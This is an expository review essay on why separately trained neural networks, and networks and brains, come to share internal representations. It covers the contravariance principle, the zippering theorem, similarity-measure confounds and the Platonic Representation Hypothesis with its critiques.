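Yamins and Nayebi measure how hard a task is for a layer by m(ε), the smallest number of used units at that layer in any network of the given architecture with a loss of at most ε. Loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. They prove that if the layer has d units, at least a fraction m(ε)/d of A's units have partners in B.

With m = 90 and d = 100, at least 90% of A's units must match. With m = 20, only 20% are guaranteed to match. More may match, because by the theorem every unit that A uses has a partner, even if another network could use fewer.

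This measure of difficulty never conflicts with Cao and Yamins's ranking by set inclusion. If every network that solves ImageNet also solves some simpler task, that includes the one with the fewest used units, so the simpler task cannot have a higher m.

In deep networks, however, m can be 0 at every layer even when the task is very hard. Suppose a network has 20 equally wide layers, and 19 would be enough to reach the required loss. Any one layer could keep all its units permanently switched on, which would make it affine, and the network could still reach that loss with the other 19. That layer would have no used units, so its m is 0. The same reasoning applies to each of the other layers, so m/d guarantees nothing at any layer. When a network has more layers than it needs, the match depends on how many units A uses, which is a result of training as well as of the task.

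Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. The guarantee falls from m/d to

m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the typical errors of the affine maps at the two layers, ‖W‖ is the size of B's weights between them, and κ is a positive constant that depends on the class of networks and on how closely two units must agree to count as a match. If m = 90, d = 100, ‖W‖ = 2 and both errors are 0.1, then κ = 0.1 gives a guarantee of 81%, while κ = 0.03 gives none at all. Yamins and Nayebi prove that κ is above zero, but they do not calculate it for any real architecture.

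### Working backwards from the last layer

The theorem about neighbouring layers does not explain why separately trained networks should be weakly aligned in the first place. Yamins and Nayebi use their second result, the zippering theorem, to explain why copies of a network become less aligned after each nonlinearity and then more aligned again.

Suppose A and B are weakly aligned at their last layer, and both are minimal, meaning roughly that no unit's contribution duplicates what other units in its layer provide. The last layer's totals are weighted sums of the outputs of the layer below. In minimal networks there is generally only one way to write a given function as such a sum, so the units in the layer below must match. Yamins and Nayebi then repeat the argument layer by layer towards the input.

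The exceptions involve what Yamins and Nayebi call null networks. A null network is a stack of layers that each change the signal but together return it unchanged. If we could insert one near the start of A and another near the end of B, the outputs would still match but the layers in between would not. They prove that minimality excludes most of these cases. The rest take up no volume in the space of possible weights, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. Weights picked uniformly at random from the whole space would miss them with probability 1.

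When the match at the last layer is only approximate, the guaranteed fraction of matching units at an earlier layer is

1 − e²·ΠL² / ((1 − θ)²·d)

Here e is the mismatch at the last layer, θ is how closely two units must agree to count as matched (1 is perfect agreement), and d is the width of the earlier layer. Each step back has its own value of L, which limits how much larger the mismatch can be at a layer than at the one after it. ΠL² is the product of the squares of these values. The theorem applies only when e is small enough.

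For example, if d = 100, θ = 0.9, e = 0.1 and L = 2 at every step, the denominator is 1, so the guarantee is 1 − 0.01·ΠL².

| Layers back from the last | ΠL² | Guaranteed fraction of matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 256 | none |
| 5 | 1,024 | none |

A guarantee of 0.96 five layers back would require e to fall from 0.1 to about 0.006. But if every L were 1, the guarantee would be 0.99 at any depth. How useful the theorem is for a deep network therefore depends on L, which Yamins and Nayebi have not computed.

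There is some reason to expect L to be large. It must exceed 1 when a layer shrinks differences, because a small mismatch after the layer can then come from a bigger one before it. Yamins and Nayebi explain the measured zippering pattern by this shrinking, saying that each layer's weights remove differences between the two copies that remain after the previous nonlinearity. The more a layer shrinks differences, the less one can infer about earlier layers from a match at the end.

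The guarantee is also strongest near the output and weakest near the input. Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite pattern in image classifiers, where agreement was highest in the earliest layers. Their result is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum, but it suggests that something else accounts for much of the agreement in those layers.

### The same task or the same function?

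The zippering theorem assumes that the networks' outputs already match, but two networks can perform a task equally well without computing the same function. An ImageNet classifier gives each photograph 1,000 scores, one per category, so a picture of a cat also gets scores for "fox" and "lorry". Two classifiers can each name 80% of the photographs correctly while failing on different ones and giving different values for most of the scores.

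Yamins and Nayebi write that performing a hard task is enough to force individual units to match. That would be the full contravariance principle, but proving it requires showing that networks with equal performance have matching outputs, which the zippering theorem assumes. A demanding enough task might make the outputs match. If the task specifies every output for a wide range of inputs, networks that perform it almost perfectly must have almost the same outputs. A task that only requires naming the best category for a photograph specifies much less about the outputs.

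In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR and found six distinct solutions, which fell into two families. All six solve the task, but the two families compute different functions on the inputs around the four XOR points. Similarity tables from opposite families were almost uncorrelated. The zippering theorem does not cover this case because its proof relies on outputs that agree over a continuous range of inputs.

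Difficulty also plays only an indirect part in the zippering theorem. The bound does not contain m, so two minimal networks with matching outputs would match internally even if their task were easy. A hard task helps by making a network use units that might otherwise be redundant. Shrinking the network could have the same effect, which supports Cao and Yamins's advice about small networks, despite Huang and colleagues' results.

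### Are real networks close to minimal?

Yamins and Nayebi argue that the many weights in modern networks don't show that they are far from minimal, because the number to compare with m is the width of a layer. A network can have many interchangeable settings of its weights and still use most of the units in each layer. Yamins and Nayebi point out that the layers of a ResNet are fairly narrow for a task as demanding as ImageNet. A standard vision transformer represents each image patch with 768 numbers and has 3,072 units in the hidden layer of each block.

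They also point out that larger language models keep improving when researchers increase data and computation along with size. If the extra units did nothing, the loss should stop falling. This is reasonable evidence that added capacity is useful, but it shows only that a larger network can reach a lower loss, and m depends on the target loss. A network may still have many more units than it needs for the loss it has reached.

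Yamins and Nayebi call this a plausible starting assumption and acknowledge that nobody has measured it. To measure it, they suggest narrowing one layer at a time, removing units and tracking how performance falls, or retraining with restricted widths. They speculate that evolution favours minimal networks in brains because these save energy.

Training could also undermine the theorem by favouring the exceptional cases. These cases take up no volume in the space of possible weights, so they would be unimportant if weights were spread evenly over it, but gradient descent does not spread them evenly. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it should favour the exceptions, and they leave the question for future work. Research on ReLU networks does suggest that redundancy varies a lot between settings of the weights. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick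 (2023) note that some networks allow only reordering or rescaling of units without changing the function, while others allow further, hidden changes.

Researchers also need to know which layers to compare. The main theorem concerns networks of equal depth, though Yamins and Nayebi say the proof still works for networks of unequal depth if each step has a counterpart. They also prove a version in which the counterparts of one layer's units are spread over several nearby layers of the other network. When a network is compared with a brain, it is uncertain which layer corresponds to which brain area. In some of the best networks on Brain-Score, the layer that matches V2 comes after the one that matches V4. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this reversed order to the small and specialised set of textures in the V2 test.

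Cortex also departs from the theorem's assumptions in more basic ways. Neurons do not apply an exact ReLU or softplus, visual cortex has recurrent connections, and an animal's brain was not trained to produce ImageNet labels. Yamins and Nayebi expect the ideas to extend to recurrent networks and other nonlinearities, but they conclude that convergence with brains is probably inevitable only for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

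The proofs are new and fill a long appendix. Yamins and Nayebi had known the theorem about neighbouring layers for some years, but they say the key steps for zippering became clear only when they worked with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro, which proposed the definition of minimality for softplus networks and suggested the proof of one of the main lemmas. They checked the final proofs themselves.

### How spare units can swamp a similarity score

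Theiss and colleagues argue that contravariance need not hold for networks with more units than their function requires. They study networks with one hidden layer and ask how much that layer can change without changing the output for any input. They show that all the weight changes they consider amount to adding, duplicating and rescaling hidden units.

Adding units is the easiest to picture. Suppose one hidden unit responds to three images with 1, 1 and 0. We add a second unit that responds with 0, 10 and 10, and set its outgoing weight to zero so that it doesn't affect the output. The table shows the dot products between the layer's responses to each pair of images, which Theiss and colleagues use to measure similarity.

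| Pair of images | Original unit only | With the added unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 100 |

Images 1 and 2 were the most similar pair, and now images 2 and 3 are, although the network behaves exactly as before.

Theiss and colleagues compare such tables with a fixed reference, which could come from brain recordings. They prove that, for ReLU networks, the range of possible scores grows with the layer's width up to a limit that is the same whatever function the network computes. For inputs with as many dimensions as photographs, the range typically extends from almost perfect agreement to almost perfect disagreement. With P images, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 spare units are enough to reach the limit, which is 4,185 units for 92 images and about 3.3 million for 2,560.

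These results show what is possible, but training may never produce such extreme cases. Theiss and colleagues also show what would prevent them. Under certain conditions, the equivalent network with the smallest sum of squared weights and constants has no idle units, each feature counts according to its contribution to the output, and the similarity table is the same at every width. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which pushes networks towards this solution. Huang and colleagues found that a penalty on complex connections made recurrent networks more alike, which is consistent with this.

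Another difficulty, raised by Theiss and colleagues, is that in practice engineers build larger networks for harder tasks. If the network grows with the task, the number of ways to implement a solution may not shrink.

Yamins and Nayebi can accept nearly all of this, because they assume minimality. They use an earlier version of the same work to extend their theorems to RSA and CKA. They split a layer's similarity table into a core, which matched networks share, and a remainder that comes from copies and other irrelevant features. The remainder can dominate the raw score, so two networks with the same function and the same kinds of unit can look unrelated under RSA. Unlike copies, idle units with their own responses also disrupt weak alignment, because the other network may have no units that predict those responses.

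Yamins and Nayebi think researchers should stop looking for the one right measure, because with hard enough tasks a match on a looser measure implies a match on a stricter one. This advice seems premature for raw RSA and CKA, which need correcting first. In figures they cite from Soni and colleagues, regression scores across a large group of models correlate at 0.73 with RSA scores and 0.67 with CKA scores, and RSA and CKA scores correlate at 0.64. The disagreement could come from redundant units in the models or from electrodes that happen to sample many similar neurons, which has the same effect as duplication.

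Their theory predicts that, among networks that perform well, regression scores should track behaviour more closely than raw RSA or CKA scores do. Bo and colleagues found the reverse, but Yamins and Nayebi point out that many of the networks in that comparison had random filters and performed poorly. Repeating the comparison using only networks that perform well would be a fair test.

### Where to look in a transformer

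A transformer passes information along a residual stream, a running total to which every block adds its results. Each block has an attention branch, which mixes information from different parts of the input, and an MLP branch, which applies a small ordinary network with its own hidden layer.

Yamins and Nayebi show that the argument about bends works in the MLP branch, where a nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately. In the attention branch, whole attention heads (the parallel components that do the mixing) match, apart from differences that don't change a head's effect. Individual units in the residual stream need not match, because no such nonlinearity acts on them. The residual streams of two networks can still be weakly aligned from layer to layer.

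This could explain why Kapoor and colleagues found that rotating the activity of vision transformers did not lower the match between single units. Yamins and Nayebi think the test was run on the residual stream, where single units should not be expected to match. If so, the same test on the hidden units of the MLP branch should give a clearly higher score before rotation than after.

### Linear networks and an elephant

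Braun and colleagues analyze a simpler case more completely, networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. The hidden layer is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged but can stretch and skew the hidden layer by any amount. The hidden layer can also carry information the task does not need, as long as the output weights cancel it.

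In an example from Braun and colleagues, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy of categories. They chose weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden representations of the items traced the outline of an elephant. The table of similarities between these representations had plenty of structure, but none of it reflected the hierarchy.

This does not contradict Yamins and Nayebi's theorems. A linear network has no bends and therefore no used units, so their theorem about neighbouring layers guarantees nothing about it. But the linear case does show how much their result depends on the nonlinearity, because even perfect success at a task leaves a linear network's hidden layer almost unconstrained.

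Braun and colleagues also find that choosing the solution with the smallest weights removes that freedom and gives a unique similarity table, as does requiring resistance to noise in the weights. Requiring good performance on new data or resistance to noise in the input does not make the table unique. Theiss and colleagues later found the same result for smallest weights in nonlinear networks.

A network with a single hidden unit shows why noise in the weights matters. Let the output be w₂w₁x, with w₂w₁ = 1 and x = 1, and add independent noise with a small variance s² to each weight. The variance of the output error is then about s²(w₁² + w₂²). If both weights are 1, this is 2s². If w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, it is about 100s², although the two networks compute the same function without noise. The more robust network also has smaller weights overall. If noisy synapses constrain brains in a similar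 way, brains may have less freedom than the elephant suggests, but the constraint would come from the need for robustness, not from the difficulty of the task.

Another result supports the same conclusion. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks that generalise better do not necessarily have more closely aligned representations. It proves this for two-layer linear networks and finds the same in simulations of nonlinear ones. Alignment depends on the amount of training data and the noise in it.

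### What an agent has to remember

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a related theorem about agents that act with incomplete information. An agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. In each test, the agent bets yes or no on whether a certain event will follow if it takes certain actions. Its regret is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible rate, as a fraction of that best rate.

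Suppose the event has an 80% chance after one history and a 20% chance after another. The best bet is "yes" after the first history and "no" after the second, and each wins 80% of the time. A wrong bet wins only 20% of the time, which is three quarters less than the best rate, so its regret is 0.75. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both histories, it must bet "yes" with the same probability q each time. Its regret is then 0.75(1 − q) after the first history and 0.75q after the second, which averages 0.375 whatever q is. An agent with lower average regret must therefore have different memory states after the two histories.

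Nayebi then considers two agents whose regret on the same tests shrinks to zero. If each agent's memory makes only the distinctions that the confident bets require, the state of one memory determines the state of the other. Like the zippering theorem, this theorem therefore relies on a form of minimality and applies to easy tests as well as hard ones. Adding tests enlarges the smallest sufficient memory, but that memory is unique even without them. Harder tests make more difference to agents that remember more than they need, because such tests enlarge the part of memory that the agents must have in common.

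Nayebi stresses that the result covers only what the tests measure. Two agents may differ in how they represent anything else. The correspondence between their memories could also be as complicated as an arbitrary lookup table, in which case no linear regression would detect it. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems reach a much stronger conclusion, that an affine map can match the networks, but they also assume much more about the networks.

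## What does the principle add to the claim that AI systems converge?

Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why networks resemble brains, but others have since used their principle to support a larger claim about AI. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. They cite Cao and Yamins for one of their three explanations for this convergence. The principle gives that explanation some support but covers much less than the whole claim.

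### Anna Karenina and the snowflakes

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that perform equally well can be completely different inside, even if only their random starting weights differed. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. The name refers to Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike.

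Bansal and colleagues tested which is closer to the truth using a technique called stitching. They joined the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another, with a simple new layer in between, and trained only the new layer. If the stitched network performs well, the lower layers must supply the information the upper layers need. Two copies of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, could be joined at any layer with at most about 3 percentage points more error. On ImageNet, networks trained without labels could be joined to one trained with labels with up to 5 points more error. Stitching an untrained network to a trained one worked badly, especially at the higher layers, so the new layer was not doing the recognition by itself.

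These results favour the Anna Karenina scenario, but two networks can be stitched together successfully and still differ a good deal, because the new layer can discard any feature that the upper layers do not use. In one comparison between a network trained with labels and one trained without, stitching lowered performance by at most 3 points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers.

Huh and colleagues also expect the shared representation to capture which events in the world tend to occur together. They picture the world as a series of events, which cameras record as images and people describe in words, so a network trained on images and a network trained on text both learn about the same events.

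### Do more capable models agree more?

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They measured how well each model transferred to the tasks in a collection called VTAB, grouped the models by their scores, and measured how similar the models within each group were. Models that solved more of the tasks were more alike than those that solved fewer.

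Their measure was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each image, they listed the images with the closest representations in model A, did the same for model B, and calculated the fraction that appeared on both lists. If each list has ten images and the lists share four, the overlap for that image is 0.4. The score is the average overlap across all images.

This is close to the test the contravariance principle needs, because it concerns typical pairs of successful networks and not just the number of solutions. But the models in each group differed in size, architecture and training data as well as ability, so any of these could have contributed to the trend.

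Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. The CLIP models, which were trained on captions, agreed most with the language models. Further training on ImageNet categories reduced that agreement, which suggests that a narrower task can pull a model away from the shared representation.

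The highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak agreement. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, two unrelated models would share 10/1,023 of their neighbours on average, a score of about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is well above chance, but it means that more than eight of the ten neighbours differ on average.

### Do large models only look more alike?

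Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. One cause is the width of their layers. In both tables that CKA compares, each image has a large dot product with itself. As a layer gets wider, these entries increasingly outweigh the others, and the tables look alike even if the models have nothing in common. For random activity in two layers with d units each and n images, the expected score is roughly d/(d + n), which is 0.5 when there are as many units as images. Real activity is less random, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still grows with width.

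The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance, while two models with six layers each give only 36. This practice also affects comparisons with brains.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and recompute the score many times. They apply each shuffle to all the layers and take the highest score, as in the original analysis. The resulting scores are those the two models would get from unrelated data. They then set a threshold τ that only a small share of the shuffled scores exceed, commonly 5%. If s is the observed score and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

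A made-up example shows how this can remove a trend:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Threshold from shuffled pairs | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated score | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 1,024 pairs of images and text, using 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. They measured how closely each similarity score tracked the language models' ability.

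| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend largely disappeared in the global measures, which depend on the distances or dot products between all pairs of items, but it remained in nearest neighbours. Comparisons between video and text gave a similar result. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable models increasingly agree on which items are close to one another but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours. They call this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that shared the whole arrangement would also share their neighbours.

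Their main analysis did not repeat the comparison of 78 vision models. The result of that comparison probably still holds, because it used nearest neighbours, and the overlap expected by chance between a single pair of layers depends on the number of neighbours and images, not on the model's width.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes how to read the correction, because the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale. Nearest-neighbour overlap measures which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. The paper therefore introduces a global measure based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The measure compares which links two models' trees share and ignores the lengths of those links. After calibration, the trees of more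 capable models still shared more links. The trend weakened when the lengths of the shared links also had to agree.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this measure is less global than it seems, because every spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared.

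Shi and colleagues also question whether the loss of the trend in CKA is real. The threshold for the best-matching pair of layers rises when a model's activity spreads over more dimensions, so subtracting it can hide a real increase in similarity. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibration changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of individual models. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They conclude that the question of global convergence remains open.

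Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the size of the test. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues found that it collapses when the test includes many more items but counts the same number of neighbours. Ten neighbours among 1,000 items are the closest 1%, but among 100,000 they are the closest 0.01%, so the larger test measures much finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the number of items. So models seem to agree more on broad groupings than on fine detail, as separately trained vision networks do.

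### Where the principle enters the argument

Huh and colleagues borrow an idea from Cao and Yamins, that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, and call it the multitask scaling hypothesis. Each task and each training example rules out some representations. Huh and colleagues count ordinary language modelling as a large set of tasks, because predicting the next word in varied text requires many different abilities.

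If a second model learns everything the first one did plus something more, the hypothesis follows from the definition, just as the contravariance principle does. Both have the same gap, since having fewer solutions does not guarantee that typical solutions are more alike. The hypothesis has another gap when models learn different tasks, because the representations that suit tasks A, B and C are a subset of those that suit A and B, but need not have anything in common with those that suit D, E and F.

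A further problem is that adding tasks can force models to include the same information but cannot stop them from including other things as well. A representation that is good enough for a hundred tasks is still good enough with a thousand irrelevant features added. Huh and colleagues ask what would prevent a model with a billion parameters from learning something needlessly complicated. Their answer is a simplicity bias, the tendency of deep networks to find simple fits to their data, which they expect to be stronger in larger networks. This bias serves the same purpose in their argument as minimality does in the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi.

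Huh and colleagues also propose that network size itself promotes convergence. If there is one best representation for a given objective, small networks may be unable to express it and learn different approximations instead, while larger networks can all reach it.

Huh and colleagues' claim that larger networks agree more goes beyond the contravariance principle, which Yamins and Nayebi state for a fixed architecture size. Larger networks have more possible solutions, so from the principle's reasoning alone we would expect them to vary more. The claim may still be right, and some experiments with recurrent networks support it, but the reason would have to be better optimisation or a preference for simple solutions. AI developers usually increase size, data and the range of tasks together, so if successive models become more similar, it is hard to tell which of these caused it.

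### A world where convergence is certain

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. The world consists of separate events, and each event produces exactly one image and one caption that no other event produces. A network receives pairs of images and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from random pairs. To do this as well as possible, it has to make the dot product of two representations equal, up to a constant, to

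log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding images a and b together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If each image makes up 10% of all observations, chance alone would pair them 1% of the time. If they actually occur together 4% of the time, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4.

Captions of the same events occur together exactly as often as the images do. A language network trained in the same way must therefore learn the same table of dot products, even though it was never given images.

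This proof does not depend on the difficulty of the task. The networks agree because their data have the same statistics and their objectives have the same best solution, and they would agree just as well in a world with only five events. The proof therefore supports the Platonic hypothesis, but not the claim that the contravariance principle explains it.

Huh and colleagues also expect two models to agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs, and no photograph can fully express "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example they credit to a reviewer. As a rough test, they used a language model to shorten detailed captions and found that agreement between language and vision models was higher for the more detailed versions.

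The conclusion is also weaker when the networks have different objectives. Shi and colleagues prove, for a related simplified model, that given enough data, two networks with different objectives of this general type agree on which pairs of items are closer but not on how much closer. This would be consistent with networks agreeing on neighbours but not on distances, although some results on ordinary trained networks contradicted what their theorems predict.

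### Different tasks

The contravariance principle is about different solutions to the same task, while the Platonic hypothesis is about solutions to different tasks, such as predicting words and recognising pictures, in the same underlying world. Cao and Yamins expect systems' solutions to differ to the extent that their tasks, constraints and resources differ, so their argument alone gives no reason to expect a language model to resemble a vision model.

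The principle gives a reason to expect networks trained on different tasks to converge only if the tasks require much of the same information. In Park's experiment with cities, networks with no task in common still formed similar maps, because every task depended on where the cities were. Language and vision may overlap similarly, since knowing which animals are alike helps one model predict text about cats and dogs and helps another recognise them. Huh and colleagues accordingly limit their claim of convergence to systems that perform well on many tasks, and say that a system for predicting protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane.

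Yamins and Nayebi say that the Platonic hypothesis concerns a minimum level of alignment between solutions to different tasks, and that this minimum is much lower than the one for two solutions to the same task. They do not say how much lower. The scores researchers report for the two cases are hard to compare, because stretching a representation in one direction can change which items are nearest neighbours but does not affect Yamins and Nayebi's weak alignment. Yamins and Nayebi also note that the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis is still mostly empirical, though they hope that mathematical methods like theirs will soon apply to it.

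### The same images without the hard task

Networks may agree because they learned from the same data, regardless of how hard their tasks were. Bansal and colleagues tested something close to this by keeping the CIFAR-10 images but replacing the ten categories with two, animals and objects. The new task is easier in Cao and Yamins's sense, because any network that can sort images into the ten categories can also tell animals from objects.

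They then stitched the lower layers of the network trained on two categories to the upper layers of an ordinary network. Throughout the first half of the network, the layers from the easier task worked about as well as the originals. The same was true of networks trained with 10% or 50% of the labels replaced by random ones, but not of one trained on entirely random labels.

This shows that a network can learn most of what the early layers need from an easy task if it is trained on the same images. The labels mattered more in the later layers, so difficulty could still have an effect there. But Bansal and colleagues did not test the principle's prediction that two networks trained on the easy task differ from each other more than two trained on the hard task do.

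Large AI models probably have more in common than these small networks did. Many learn from overlapping text and photographs from the internet, and most use similar architectures. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to make systems that reason as people do, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. Both could make models more alike even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

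### What the study of brains contributes

Comparisons with the brain partly avoid this problem, because engineers did not build the brain and it did not learn from their datasets. Also, in 2021, three years before Huh and colleagues made their claim, Cao and Yamins gave their reason for expecting convergence, with brains in mind. The similarities later found between AI models are therefore closer to a test of the idea than they would be if someone had invented it to explain them.

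*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) turns the Platonic hypothesis into a test of this kind. If larger, more competent models are closer to a representation of reality, and brains have such a representation too, then those models should also match brains better. For vision, recordings from macaques support this only until models reach moderate accuracy, after which the match stops improving. Huh and colleagues cite early results from Yamins and colleagues as evidence that models are becoming more like brains, but the plateau makes that evidence weaker than it was in 2014.

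Resemblance to the brain is not completely independent evidence either. Researchers modeled early convolutional networks on visual cortex. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so some of their resemblance to human brains could come from the training data. Comparisons with macaque brains avoid this second problem because macaques did not produce the training data, but people still took the photographs and chose the labels that the vision models learned from.

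Neuroscientists also bring experience with controls. Cao and Yamins compared a good neural score with the weaker scores of several controls. Gröger and colleagues did something similar for AI models, using shuffled pairs to show what score to expect when there is no relationship.

A noise ceiling would help researchers interpret the overlap of 0.16. They could give the same language model two captions for each picture, written by different people, and measure how much its neighbours overlap between the two sets. If that overlap were 0.2, 0.16 would be close to the best a vision model could achieve, but if it were 0.8, most of the structure would still be unshared. Comparing two copies of the same language model trained from different random starts would show how much of the disagreement comes from training alone.

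### Agreement and truth

Even if difficult tasks force models towards the same representation, that would not show that the representation is accurate. Networks can learn any feature that helps with their task, including the watermarks that some accurate ImageNet networks rely on. Two networks that both use watermarks resemble each other more as a result, but this similarity reflects a fact about photographs on the internet, not about the objects in them.

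Cao and Yamins avoid this problem because they only want to show that parts of a network correspond to parts of the brain, and they say that modellers need not call their models true. Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth, so they also need to show that agreement between models indicates accuracy.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis that AI systems converge lacks a criterion for what a representation is about. Philosophers discuss this as the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activity appears for horses and also for cows in fog, it could represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "horse or cow in fog" and always be right. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't settle which, since that network may respond to the same mixture. The paper suggests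 that a better version of the hypothesis may need to consider what a system uses its representations for. The contravariance principle already starts from the task, so it could contribute to such an account, but a representation can be useful for a task without being accurate.

Huh and colleagues suggest that if models are converging on an accurate model of reality, language models should state fewer falsehoods as they grow, provided that their training data are complete and varied enough. The contravariance principle gives no reason to expect this when the data don't meet that condition. If a common mistake appears throughout the training text, every model that learns to predict the text well has to learn the mistake too, and requiring more accurate prediction would make the models agree on it more closely.
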